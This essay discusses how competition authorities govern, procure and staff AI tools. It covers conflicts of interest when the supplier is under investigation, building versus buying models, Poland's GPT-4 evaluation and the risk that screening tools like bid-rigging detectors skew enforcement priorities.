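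The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) bases its AI work on four principles, which May lists as safety, ethics, transparency and accountability. These principles don't determine how many false flags are acceptable or who may approve a new tool.

May wants the leaders of an authority to decide such questions before staff start experimenting. They would first map the risks of every likely use, including unofficial ones, and decide how much risk to accept and what to forbid. Staff would then propose each new use with its purpose and risks, and the authority would check it against those limits. It could pilot a tool, as Argentina's authority did with a platform for sharing confidential information. It would also need a plan for expanding the use of tools that work. He adds that a policy document is unlikely to succeed if nobody tests whether staff follow it.

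His best argument is that doing nothing is also a choice, because staff have AI on their phones. An authority without a policy probably has people using AI anyway, with no record of what they entered. In the Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust*, Schrepel calls May's combination of limits and expansion plans "a workable agenda".

May offers no evidence that authorities governed in this way make fewer mistakes. If central approval takes six months, staff may go back to the tools on their phones. The case officers who use a tool every day often understand its weaknesses best, so they need an easy way to report problems and to have a tool withdrawn. Leaders should set the limits, but they need those reports to set them well.

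### Buying from a firm under investigation

Competition authorities often investigate large technology companies, which also sell most of the AI and cloud services that the authorities might want. Global Competition Review reports that authorities in Singapore and Poland use OpenAI's technology, while those in Colombia and Pakistan use Microsoft's cloud. The European Commission has fined Microsoft more than once, including for not showing users a browser choice screen.

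CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. If the FTC used either company's model to analyse the documents it had demanded from that company, it would be relying on a supplier's product to review evidence against the supplier.

The most obvious danger is that the supplier might be able to learn what investigators suspect if they send their questions to a model on its servers. Contracts and encryption reduce this risk. A second danger is that the model's output might favour its maker, even if nobody intended it to. An authority could test for this by swapping company names in a set of old documents and checking whether the model's summaries change. Dependence is a third danger, because an authority that has built its whole document system around one supplier may hesitate to bring a case against it, or may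 be unable to switch suppliers when it does.

May advises authorities to prefer suppliers that are independent of anyone with an interest in influencing the authorities' work. Applied strictly, this advice would exclude nearly every large AI company, since the authorities might have to investigate any of them. It would also raise questions about smaller products such as Aiscension, May's example of a tool that began inside a private firm. The law firm DLA Piper developed Aiscension, and large law firms defend companies against competition authorities.

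A more practical rule would be to accept the general conflict of interest and act on specific ones. Once an authority opens a case against a supplier, it would move the file to a system that the supplier can't reach and use another company's model. It can do that quickly only if it has tested the second model in advance. It should also tell the court which model it used, or the supplier's rivals might later claim that the investigation was too soft.

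### Building or buying

Canada, Austria, Italy and Luxembourg have created their own language models, according to Global Competition Review. They probably did not train a leading model from scratch, since that costs far more than a competition authority can spend. May expects authorities to start from relatively open models, which they can adapt and run themselves. An authority that does this still depends on whoever trained the original model, but it holds its own copy.

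| Arrangement | Who might see the files | Who can change the model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model on the supplier's servers | The authority and possibly the supplier | The supplier | A suspect may control the tool |
| Commercial model on a government cloud | The authority and the cloud's operator | The supplier, through updates | Still depends on the supplier's licence |
| Open model on the authority's own servers | The authority | The authority | Needs skilled staff and may perform less well |

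The third arrangement is the safest against conflicts of interest, and it lets the authority keep the exact version of the system it used in a case. May adds that it can be cheaper and easier to tailor, and that building the system helps staff understand the technology companies they investigate. But it can involve long preparation and false starts, and an authority that runs its own system badly may leak more information than a good supplier would.

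Staff are the scarcest resource. In 2025, Canada's digital branch had 55 members, Austria's unit for forensics, data and AI had four technical experts, and Peru had one person working full time on computational projects. Brazil's Cérebro relies on staff borrowed from other public bodies, who often leave for better jobs. If the only person who understands a screen leaves, the authority that built or bought it can no longer check it.

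May suggests that several small authorities could pay for a common tool or ask for bids together, which would also give them more power over a supplier. However, one flaw in a shared tool would affect every authority that used it. Authorities can also share training. Mondaq describes an EU project that began in January 2026 and trains staff at 15 national authorities in AI and data skills.

Poland's experience illustrates how an authority can trust a purchased model too easily. Its competition and consumer authority compared how well GPT-4 and human analysts found patterns on websites. The model found the patterns the analysts had found and sometimes others they had missed. The authority praised its "unbiased precision, free from fatigue or cognitive bias". GPT-4 doesn't get tired, but its agreement with the analysts doesn't show that it is unbiased, because both may miss the same patterns.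 The published account also gives no figure for false alarms.

### When the tools choose the cases

Even an accurate tool can distort an authority's work. Detecting bid rigging is the most common specific use in *Computational Antitrust*, where Schrepel names Australia, Spain, Japan, Lithuania, Pakistan and Slovenia among the countries that have built tools for it. Tender data are plentiful and rigged bids leave numerical traces. Schrepel worries that authorities will therefore pursue what their tools can detect and neglect conduct that is just as harmful but harder to measure. He calls this "algorithmic capture", meaning that an authority's capabilities determine its priorities when it should be the other way round.

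Screening tools could shift an authority's priorities without anyone deciding to change them. A cartel unit might receive 20 leads a month from a screen, each with a score and a chart, while a complaint that an asphalt company is shutting out newcomers arrives as a long letter with no data. The leads are easier to start on, and a manager can count them. After a few years, the unit might have specialists in tenders but nobody who knows how to handle such a complaint. Someone also has to set the threshold for flagging a lead, and Schrepel points out that this moves part of the authority's discretion into a technical setting that few people understand.

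Schrepel also replies that some authorities are widening their sources. Chile's software has collected more than 360,000 news articles. Colombia has a tool that monitors 64 public bodies for new regulations that might harm competition. Italy's data scientists have reverse-engineered how hotel and shopping sites rank their offers. Poland has used eye tracking and measurements of brain activity to study websites that manipulate consumers. When Schrepel and Ribera Martinez asked authorities what the tools had made possible, some named the range of conduct they could now examine.

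The reply is only partly convincing. A news scanner helps an authority notice more, but the authority may still open the cases that are easiest to prove with data. Conduct that leaves no public trace, such as a private promise between two employers not to hire each other's staff, remains hard to detect with any of these tools.

The older methods also had blind spots. An authority that waits for confessions mainly finds cartels whose members have fallen out or become afraid, and one that waits for complaints hears mostly from firms that can afford lawyers. Bid rigging also deserves a lot of attention, because taxpayers pay for it and rarely find out. An increase in bid-rigging cases might mean that authorities had neglected them before.

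An authority could find out which is happening by recording how each case began, the type of conduct involved and the approximate harm at stake. If its tools mainly produced small tender cases while serious complaints waited longer than before, Schrepel's worry would be justified. The authority could also reserve some of its investigators' time for cases that software had not flagged.
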